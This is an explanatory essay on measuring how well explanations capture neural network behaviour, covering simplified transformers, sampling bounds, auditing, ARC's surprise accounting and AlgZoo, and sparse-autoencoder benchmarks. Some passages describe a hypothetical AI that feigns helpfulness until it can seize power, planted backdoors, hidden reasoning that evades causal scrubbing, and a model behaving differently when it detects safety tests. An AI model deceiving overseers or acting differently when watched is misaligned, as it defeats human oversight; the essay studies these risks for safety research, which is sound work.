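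Researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose opening brackets came at least ten positions earlier. They did this perfectly for patterns of opening and closing seen in training, and almost perfectly for new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting, they were about 75% accurate.

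Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing vectors computed from the brackets. One simplification compresses these vectors into a few dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible across 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but considerably different ones on new patterns. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have expected the original network to fail on patterns that it handled well.

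Another simplification made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network matched the original closely on familiar and new patterns but not on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplification can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found that the compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. Fitting the compression to a wider range of strings might help. But a method that preserves the most variation in the activations may still discard a property that accounts for little of it, even if that property is essential on unfamiliar inputs.

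The researchers found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. For networks trained on Java, simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for predictions such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. For one attention head, agreement on repeated names fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on another language. Java code nested more deeply than the training code showed no clear gap, although greater depth had caused problems in the bracket strings.

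These were small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown. But the results are a good reason to report fidelity separately for each kind of input. For example, the claim that four dimensions suffice is correct but limited in coverage if it is restricted to bracket patterns seen in training, and false without that restriction.

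### Average and worst cases

An average-case score weights each input by how often it occurs. A worst-case score considers only the input on which the explanation does worst. If $g(x)$ is the output that the explanation predicts, the two scores are

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[g(x)=f(x)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x)=f(x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One wrong prediction reduces the worst-case score to 0, even if the explanation is right about a billion other inputs.

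A compromise is to divide the inputs into groups and report the lowest group average. If an explanation predicts 99% of outputs correctly for 98% of inputs but only 20% for the remaining 2%, its overall accuracy is 97.4% and its worst-group accuracy is 20%. The worst-group score reveals this failure only if someone has separated that 2% from the rest.

Loss recovered is an average-case score, so it can be high even when an explanation leaves out most of what makes a model capable. According to *Dmitry's koan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, statistics about sequences of three or four words account for almost all of the difference in loss between an 80-billion-parameter language model and the same kind of network with random weights. But these statistics don't explain how the model solves a mathematics problem. The post concludes that a network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of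 precision".

When an explanation holds only for some inputs, measuring its performance on demanding tasks makes the score more informative. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of programming problems and a weaker model solves 30%. An explanation that recovers 80% of the stronger model's performance would solve 48%, so it must include something that the weaker model lacks. Recovering 80% of the loss on ordinary web text would be much weaker evidence of this.

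AI safety researchers have debated whether even a score of 99.9% would be enough. Suppose a highly capable AI system acts as a helpful assistant except when it could seize power. The explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of the loss on ordinary inputs, but it would be wrong on inputs that gave the system a chance to seize power. Since nobody can list the dangerous inputs in advance, critics argue that a guarantee would require explaining all of the loss on all possible inputs.

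Defenders of the score reply that "it acts as a helpful assistant" describes only the outputs. If people could understand an explanation of 99.9% of the loss, checked against the network's internals with a method such as causal scrubbing, they would probably understand nearly everything important that training had produced. A deceptive system would probably consider whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning. They concede that the missing 0.1% could still be the part that matters, or that someone could have planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs). Both sides can therefore accept that a high score is a sign of progress but not a guarantee.

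Another weakness in the defenders' argument is that a network can reason in ways that don't affect its ordinary outputs. Suppose one part of the network checks every input for a chance to seize power and never finds one in the test data. Causal scrubbing could replace this part's activations with those from other test inputs, where the check also found nothing, and the loss would stay the same. A hypothesis that omitted the part would therefore pass, unless the network also used that part for ordinary tasks.

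Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more modest use of partial explanations. Researchers explain how a model normally produces its outputs, then flag any new output that the explanation doesn't cover. They can do this without understanding the unusual behaviour in advance, but they need a reliable way to tell when the explanation no longer applies.

### What random tests can show

If there are few enough inputs, researchers can test them all, as Pîslar and colleagues did with their 64 logical expressions. Otherwise, they have to test a sample. Suppose an explanation is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random tests reveal no error is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$ and $n=3{,}000$,

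$$0.999^{3{,}000}\approx0.0497.$$

If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 tests would come back free of errors less than 5% of the time, so 3,000 tests without an error show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, showing that the failure rate is below $p$ with the same confidence takes about $3/p$ tests without an error, so a limit of one failure in a million requires about three million tests. If one error turns up, supporting the 0.1% limit takes about 4,700 tests in total instead of 3,000.

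The calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the explanation before the tests and drew the inputs at random from the distribution they care about. Even at a failure rate just below 0.1%, the explanation could be wrong almost 1,000 times a day for a system that handles a million inputs daily.

The limit on the failure rate weakens when the distribution of inputs changes. If no input becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tests, the limit rises at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the tests set no limit on failures among inputs that could never have occurred in them, or among inputs that someone deliberately searches for to make the explanation fail. A guarantee for every possible input requires checking all of them or reasoning about the model's structure.

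Limited coverage also means testing takes more data. To establish a failure rate below 0.1% for a rule that covers 1% of inputs, researchers need 3,000 inputs to which the rule applies. If they can't choose the inputs, they have to collect about 300,000.

### Auditing explanations from outside

This problem is especially severe for applicants who receive explanations from a company. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that uses a model to screen job applications and might give misleading reasons for its decisions in order to appear fair. Applicants or a regulator can pool the decisions and explanations, but they can't see the model or choose which cases to test.

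Each explanation in this framework consists of a region $R_x$ around an input $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model within that region. An anchor fits this form, since its conditions define the region and its rule predicts the same output throughout. The explanation's local loss is the share of real inputs in the region on which the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\left[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\right].$$

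For an anchor, this is one minus its precision on real inputs.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the share of explanations whose local loss reaches a chosen threshold. They don't average the losses, because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones. Suppose 5% of one company's explanations are wrong throughout their regions and the rest are perfect, while every explanation from another company is wrong on 5% of its region. The average loss is 0.05 for both. With a threshold of 0.1, 5% of the first company's explanations count as bad and none of the second's do, but lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes all of the second company's explanations count as bad.

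To estimate a local loss, an auditor needs several records from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records needed can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of inputs in the smallest region. If every region contains at least 10% of applicants, 1,000 records will put about 100 or more in each. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a million records will include only about one from that region. Their lower bound shows that every auditing method needs many records for some combination of model and explanations, though others may be easier to audit.

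The region an explanation covers can become tiny when a model has many inputs. In one mathematical example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least one-sixth of its region or cover no more than $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one point in a billion.

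The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image classifiers to have the same problem. A map of the important pixels in one photograph provides little information about any other real photograph. They are more optimistic about anchors for tables with few columns. Ribeiro and colleagues' coverage figures partly support this, since even with an average of 1.1%, a typical rule would apply to about 110 of 10,000 records. Borderline cases are still hard to audit, because few other people will meet nine separate conditions.

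A company could pass such an audit with a dishonest explanation by giving accurate rules that leave out the reasons it wants to hide. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even permission to choose the inputs would help, because an auditor could then create 3,000 cases inside one region instead of waiting for them to appear. Those cases could be realistic for a table of applicants, but if the inputs are images, many might look like nothing the model will ever receive.

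## What would full understanding of a model be, and has it been reached?

An exact copy of a network would score perfectly on several of the measures described so far, so a perfect score doesn't amount to full understanding. People who have tried to define full understanding disagree about whether it means knowing everything about a model, being able to rebuild it, or being able to deduce how well it performs.

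### Knowing everything a model knows

The philosopher Christoph Kelp defines full understanding of something as comprehensive and well-connected knowledge of it, and measures lesser understanding by its distance from that ideal. Connected knowledge matters for neural networks because anyone with access to the network can look up every parameter and still not know how any of them affects the output. But the definition alone doesn't provide a unit for measuring distance from the ideal. Suppose one engineer knows what 90 of a network's 100 neurons respond to but not how they work together, while another knows this for only 50 neurons but also knows how those 50 interact. It's unclear which engineer is closer to full understanding.

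AI safety researchers have discussed a more concrete goal: knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. It is hard to decide what "know" means here. Given enough time, a person could carry out the program's calculations on paper and choose the same moves without learning anything about Go. Someone could also claim to know that the program picks the move most likely to win, but this is true of any good program. Playing as well as the program would be more impressive, but a person might understand how it evaluates positions and still lose because it examines more of them.

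Two other interpretations are more useful. Under the first, a person should be able to answer any question about why the program prefers a move, without keeping every answer in mind at once. Under the second, a person should be able to write an equally strong program without training it. The second test is hard to pass by imitation, as long as nobody copies the trained parameters into the new program.

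Even so, some knowledge may contain little to understand. Chess endgame tables list the best play for every position with only a few pieces left. People understand the algorithm that builds the tables and can look up any position, but they can't match the tables' play from memory. It isn't obvious what a fuller understanding of the tables would be.

### Whether a compact description exists

Trained networks may be like endgame tables in this respect. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think people understand the code well but barely understand the trained network. If people had a good language for describing trained networks, they could write a powerful network directly, without any learning.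 Nobody could do this for image recognition or Go when the paper was written.

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some skills can't be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go, where a player who had learned any small number of rules could still improve considerably by learning more. Recognising objects also depends on many unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which people can't deduce from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. People could not understand even those compressed networks.

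They conclude that researchers should concentrate on how networks learn, and suggest that neuroscientists should concentrate on how brains learn. However, they don't claim to have proved that trained networks can't be understood. They accept that someone may eventually understand one, or that a more intelligent being could understand a network that humans can't.

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What does it mean to understand?*, reply that understanding a network's code doesn't amount to understanding the network, just as knowing physics doesn't amount to understanding the brain. They also argue that length doesn't explain why code is easier to understand than weights. People would understand a network's 10,000 lines of code better than its 1,000 weights, because they can trace how a mistake in one line affects everything else.

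Their first point seems right. The same code can produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the training data, so the code can't explain what either network has learned. Their own standard has three parts:

- A description must cover every level of abstraction.
- It must leave no unexplained gaps between levels.
- It must remain consistent with new facts about the system.

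They treat each part as a matter of degree, which allows for partial understanding. But nobody could be sure of having found every level of abstraction, so it would be hard to tell when a description was complete.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also compatible with a full account that is long. A network might store a million unrelated facts and use one short procedure to retrieve them. No one could remember all the facts, but someone could understand the procedure and look up any fact they needed. Whether that counts as full understanding depends on whether the observer has to hold the whole account in mind.

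### Short proofs of performance

Another way to demonstrate understanding of a model is to prove how well it performs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this in a project supported by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes how they trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then wrote several formal proofs that its accuracy was above some minimum.

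A proof that checks every possible input gives the network's exact accuracy but is very long. At the other extreme, a trivial proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The useful proofs lie between these and use the network's structure. For a given length, a proof that uses more of this structure can guarantee a higher accuracy. Understanding can therefore be measured by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

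ARC thinks the results clearly show that shorter proofs better explain why the network is accurate. But the best available guarantee became weaker as the proofs became shorter, because a proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact. Suppose a network is always right and a proof leaves 20 small interactions unexamined, each of which could lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. Their effects might cancel out in practice, but unless the proof shows this, it can guarantee only 60% accuracy.

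For this reason, ARC doesn't expect such proofs to work for large networks. It is often very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the natural guess if the digits follow no relevant pattern. ARC therefore prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. ARC produced one for the same transformer, approximating the small errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. However, an estimate can be badly wrong if everyone has overlooked something important.

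### Surprise accounting

To score a heuristic explanation, ARC asks how surprising the model's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The score is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences on which the explanation depends. Without this term, an explanation could account for anything by listing enough special facts. The second term covers whatever the explanation leaves unexplained, and a lower total is better.

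ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves that each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
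| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise when all are TRUE is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time for random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to $256\log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits.

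The next explanation compares the NOT gates in the two halves. This pattern takes one bit for each of 15 pairs of connections, and on its own it hardly improves the total. But seven more bits establish that each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. Together, the two patterns mean that the two halves always give opposite answers. One of them must therefore be TRUE, and so must the output.

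Describing the circuit's behaviour as "always TRUE" would be shorter, but it wouldn't explain why this arrangement of gates behaves that way. In this respect, surprise accounting differs from description length as a score for models.

Under ARC's definition, an explanation provides full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Finding one suitable network among about 1,000 equally likely ones, for example, takes about ten bits of optimisation. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then making the other half its opposite. This fixed seven gates, 15 pairs of connections and the final OR gate, which is 23 yes-or-no choices. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

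This definition offers a reply to Lillicrap and Kording. If a network has only memorised facts, a table of those facts can be an adequate explanation, provided no other explanation has lower total surprise. A full explanation has to be economical for the model it describes, but not short enough for a person to remember.

The definition is hard to apply because researchers have to decide which observations count as coincidences and how likely each was. They also have to estimate how much optimisation came from training, which is much harder for a trained network than for a circuit someone designed.

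### Competing with random samples

ARC mostly uses an easier test, which measures how accurately someone can estimate a model's performance with a given amount of computation. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning that they deduce it from the model's structure instead of running the model on random inputs and assuming that other inputs will give similar results.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that has a million possible inputs. An explanation of the network suggests only that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Treating those inputs as a random sample gives an estimated average of about 1. The mechanistic estimate is only 0.0001, because the 100 known outputs provide no structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs. This estimate looks foolish, but ARC believes that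 if the network always outputs 1, there is some short explanation of why, and the mechanistic estimate would also be 1 given that explanation.

A mechanistic estimate can require far fewer tests than random testing when someone knows the structure. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a disaster is $10^{-18}$, and random testing would take roughly $10^{18}$ tests to find one. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in all.

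If a model's accuracy is $p$, the average squared error of an estimate from $N$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

For an accuracy of 95.3% and 1,000 inputs, the average squared error of sampling is about 0.000045, or a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method at least matches sampling if its average squared error is no higher after the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such a method exists for every kind of model, if the method is given a suitable explanation.

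The test needs protection against cheating and luck. An explanation could simply contain the model's accuracy, which the method would then repeat, so ARC tests the method on randomly chosen questions about the model, such as its average output when some of the inputs are fixed. A method could also be close for one model by chance. For example, a guess of 95% for every network would be only 0.3 points off for a network whose true accuracy is 95.3%. ARC therefore averages the squared error over many versions of the network, with random noise added to the weights.

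### Three small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, intended as test cases for full understanding. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For example, the right answer for the sequence 3, 5, 4 is the third position.

These are recurrent networks, which process one number at a time and carry information forward in a set of hidden neurons. If $h_t$ is the list of hidden activations before the network processes the number $x_t$, the update is

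$$h_{t+1}=\operatorname{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),$$

where $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights converts the hidden activations into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a network built by hand | Estimate competes with sampling? | Fully understood? |
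|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Yes, easily | Probably |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No | No |

For two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network is wrong about once in 13,000 sequences. To explain this, ARC looked at the difference between the network's two scores, which has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$ with positive coefficients. The coefficients change at a few boundaries, which divide the possible pairs into six regions.

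In four of the regions, the same number is always larger, so the network is right as long as the appropriate coefficient is larger. In the other two, either number may be larger, and the coefficients have to be almost equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong for a thin wedge of pairs whose two numbers are nearly equal. The wedge covers about 1 in $2\pi\times2{,}048$, or 1 in 13,000, of the possible pairs, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

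The explanation depends on the following checks:

| Check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at about 11 bits each | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

The calculation gives almost exactly the right error rate, so it leaves close to 0 bits of surprise. ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC didn't measure the optimisation directly, so its claim to full understanding depends on this judgement. The claim seems reasonable for such a small network, because ARC can account for every parameter and predict the errors.

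ARC also used what it had learned to build a perfect network by hand. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the two hidden neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then $\operatorname{ReLU}(5-3)=2$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(3-5)=0$ after the second. Subtracting one neuron from the other gives a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second. The network correctly picks the first position, where the smaller number is.

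Checking every region works only because there are so few. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a deeper network the checks would soon take more bits than the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates of the accuracy that were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less certain that it has reached full understanding of this network.

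The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, of which ARC can approximately describe five. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the step before last (or zero, if that is larger), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, their activations would be roughly as follows:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
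| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far. Neurons 1 and 6 do something similar but leave out one recent number, which helps find the second-largest. For example, if leaving out a 5 lowers the maximum to 4, then 5 was the largest number and 4 is the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But the new network has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the new one. Building a network by hand therefore shows that someone understands one way to do the task, but not that they understand the trained network, which may do it another way.

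Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so ARC couldn't isolate them as it did the first five. The descriptions of those five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling. It would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough, and full understanding harder still.

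This result also complicates Lillicrap and Kording's emphasis on compactness, because it suggests that a short description can still be too complicated for researchers to understand. All 432 parameters would fit on a page or two, and the task can be stated in one sentence.

### Progress since AlgZoo

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling for the 432-parameter network. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Keane found that setting all but the largest two numbers to zero makes the network 100% accurate, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight. Keane also found that ablating almost any part of the network hurts its accuracy, and that its steps reduce to linear operations once one knows which neurons are active at each step. These findings give insight into how the network works, but the challenge requires deducing an estimate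 of its accuracy from the weights.

ARC has moved on to untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of layered networks with random weights over random inputs. Their method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them, without using samples.

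In the simplest case, a formula can replace a large sample of inputs. If the input to a neuron follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the neuron's average activation after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Later layers are harder because their inputs don't exactly follow bell curves, so the method tracks additional statistics to correct for the difference. Tracking more of them improves the estimate but takes more computation.

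For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for estimating the probabilities of rarer outputs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rule out rare failures.

But a network with random weights has no learned algorithm to discover, so this result doesn't show that anyone can explain a trained one. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the number of neurons in each, and $K$ depends on how many statistics the method tracks. With $K=3$, going from four layers to 32 of the same width would multiply this limit by $8^3$, or 512.

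ARC hopes to start from random networks and adapt its estimates at each step of training. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that good estimates for trained networks remain difficult "even for tiny models". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each and closes on 17 October 2026. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so a winning entry may not be a mechanistic estimate.

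### Modular addition

People often describe one larger network as fully reverse-engineered. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. They found that the network represents the numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 hours, and combines the angles using trigonometric identities.

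The description is fair if it refers to the algorithm. Someone who knows the algorithm could write a program that adds numbers in the same way, and could use it to make predictions about the network's weights and activations. This comes close to meeting the rebuilding criterion. It also goes further than ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers, because the algorithm came from the trained network itself.

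Proving the network's accuracy is also easy and doesn't require the explanation, because there are only $113^2=12{,}769$ possible pairs of numbers for a computer to check. A short proof that used the angles would be better evidence of understanding.

Under surprise accounting, agreement between the weights and the algorithm isn't enough by itself to establish full understanding in ARC's sense. If the network is right about every pair, and each answer would otherwise have been a random choice among 113 possibilities, the surprise without an explanation is $12{,}769\times\log_2 113$, or about 87,000 bits. Knowing the algorithm could remove most of this surprise, but researchers would have to count every coincidence in the weights that the algorithm depends on and compare the total with the optimisation supplied by training.

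ARC mentions earlier work on modular addition that aimed at full understanding, but it doesn't think researchers are close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's standard.

### Is full understanding worth pursuing?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether to pursue full understanding of large models. Barez and colleagues call the two positions ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study of sparse transformers, argued for the ambitious approach. On this view, partial understanding can't guarantee that a future system is safe, for the same reason that explaining 99.9% of the loss can't. Gao accepts that existing methods fall far short of full understanding. He proposes improving them against fairly lenient measures first, and adopting stricter ones, such as causal scrubbing, as the methods get better.

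Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for the pragmatic approach. They think researchers can make AI safer without fully understanding models, and should choose problems similar to those they expect to face with more powerful systems. Researchers should then use whatever methods work, even if those methods don't involve studying the model's internals.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this awareness and suppressed it, so they could see how the model behaved without that awareness. They didn't need to explain the whole mechanism to do this. In another example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, which let them compare the teams' methods on a problem with a known answer.

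These examples show that partial understanding can be useful, and supporters of ambitious interpretability can accept that. They worry that suppressing one sign of test awareness doesn't show that the model has no others. The pragmatists' best reply is that an approach that might eventually provide a guarantee is little help if it isn't ready when people need it. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability as harder to apply to large models but more robust against deceptive ones, and they don't think either approach is always preferable.

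AlgZoo can support either side. ARC argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model should first be able to understand these networks. A pragmatist could reply that if a network with 432 parameters is this hard to understand, full understanding of one with billions is too far off to base plans on.

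ARC's position depends on dropping the requirement that people can understand the explanation. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complicated for people to understand. An explanation could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it to estimate the network's behaviour. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

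If the observer can be an algorithm, ARC's goal is still a form of interpretability. But the people who rely on the algorithm don't automatically share its understanding. A hospital might receive a very accurate estimate of how often a model will make a dangerous mistake without its doctors knowing why the model makes it.

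## Do the measures agree, and can they be combined into one score?

A hospital choosing a model might be told that doctors can predict 80% of its outputs, or that an account of its internals recovers 90% of the loss. Before relying on either score, the hospital should ask whether the measure is valid. A valid measure gives about the same result when repeated and broadly agrees with other measures of the same property. It also predicts how well people can do the tasks they need understanding for, such as catching the model's mistakes.

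A measure can pass one of these checks and fail another. Descriptions of autoencoder features consistently score well, but they score almost as well when the network's parameters are random. People who could predict a model's apartment price estimates still missed an obvious error in one of them.

### Validating a questionnaire

Psychologists have standard methods for checking questionnaires that measure things they can't observe directly. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to the inputs, or "features", of models that use tabular data. If a bank tells an applicant that her "character" score was too low, the explanation is no use to her unless she knows what that score measures.

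The researchers collected statements from earlier work, revised them with the help of experts, focus groups and a pilot study, and ended up with 28 statements. They then recruited 1,440 people online to rate nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol and credit score. Each person rated three inputs by scoring their agreement with statements such as "I know what this feature measures" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

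Rossberg and colleagues used ratings from half of the participants to look for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. They found two groups, one about whether people understand the input and how it is measured, and the other about whether it seems a sensible basis for the prediction. The final scale has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. In the other half of the participants, two groups again fitted the ratings much better than one. A standard measure of consistency within each group ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, where 0.7 is usually considered acceptable.

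This shows that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with related ones. It doesn't show that they would give the same ratings a month later, because nobody rated the same input twice. It also doesn't show that people who claim to understand a credit score could say what it measures. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

One of the statements, about whether it is fair for the input to influence the outcome, also seems to measure something other than understanding. Someone may know what a postal code is but object to its use in lending, which would lower the postal code's score. When a focus group suggested asking about unfair inputs, the researchers decided that this wasn't a matter of understanding, but they kept the fairness statement in the scale.

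People rate the inputs before anyone has built a model, so the scale measures neither interpretability nor explainability. It could still help designers choose inputs that make explanations usable. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Explanations* with two datasets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on smokers. They selected the ten most useful inputs for each prediction and kept the five that people rated most understandable. The models remained accurate, and the researchers judged the explanations more understandable "at face value". But because they chose the inputs for their high ratings, those ratings can't confirm that the explanations improved. Confirming that requires a test with users, which they plan to carry out.

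### Agreement between scores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of whether measures agree, because researchers have scored many of them in many ways. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Developers usually judge a new design by how well it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench also tests whether the features separate concepts that people might want to change independently. In one test, researchers alter the features for "Paris" and check whether the language model's output now places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language.

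Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on such tests. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, were slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures, including reconstruction. But they scored best on five of the eight measures and were much better at separating concepts, especially when the dictionaries were large.

Reconstruction can mislead because an autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly without anyone learning anything from it. With unlimited features, it could give every possible set of activations its own feature, and only one feature would be active at a time.

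The tests in SAEBench don't directly measure usefulness either. Some are only diagnostic, and simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the measures, first running each one five times on the same autoencoder and changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by more than about $3.93s$ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

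| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting labelled concepts with five features, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue by ablating 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one classifier but not others by ablating 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, scores of 0.09 and 0.15 from single runs would not show that one autoencoder was better than another.

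Both ablation measures had worse problems than noise. When researchers ablated 500 features, the scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training had made them worse. Chanin also used artificial activations, for which the true features are known. In that test, when many features were ablated, better autoencoders tended to score lower on removing a misleading cue. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using either measure to evaluate autoencoders.

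Chanin tested whether the measures agreed by comparing how they ranked autoencoders. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures give the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. Two versions of the same concept-detection test, one using a single feature and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4. Any one correlation is rough with only four autoencoders to rank, but the weak agreement on similar autoencoders matters because developers mostly compare small variants.

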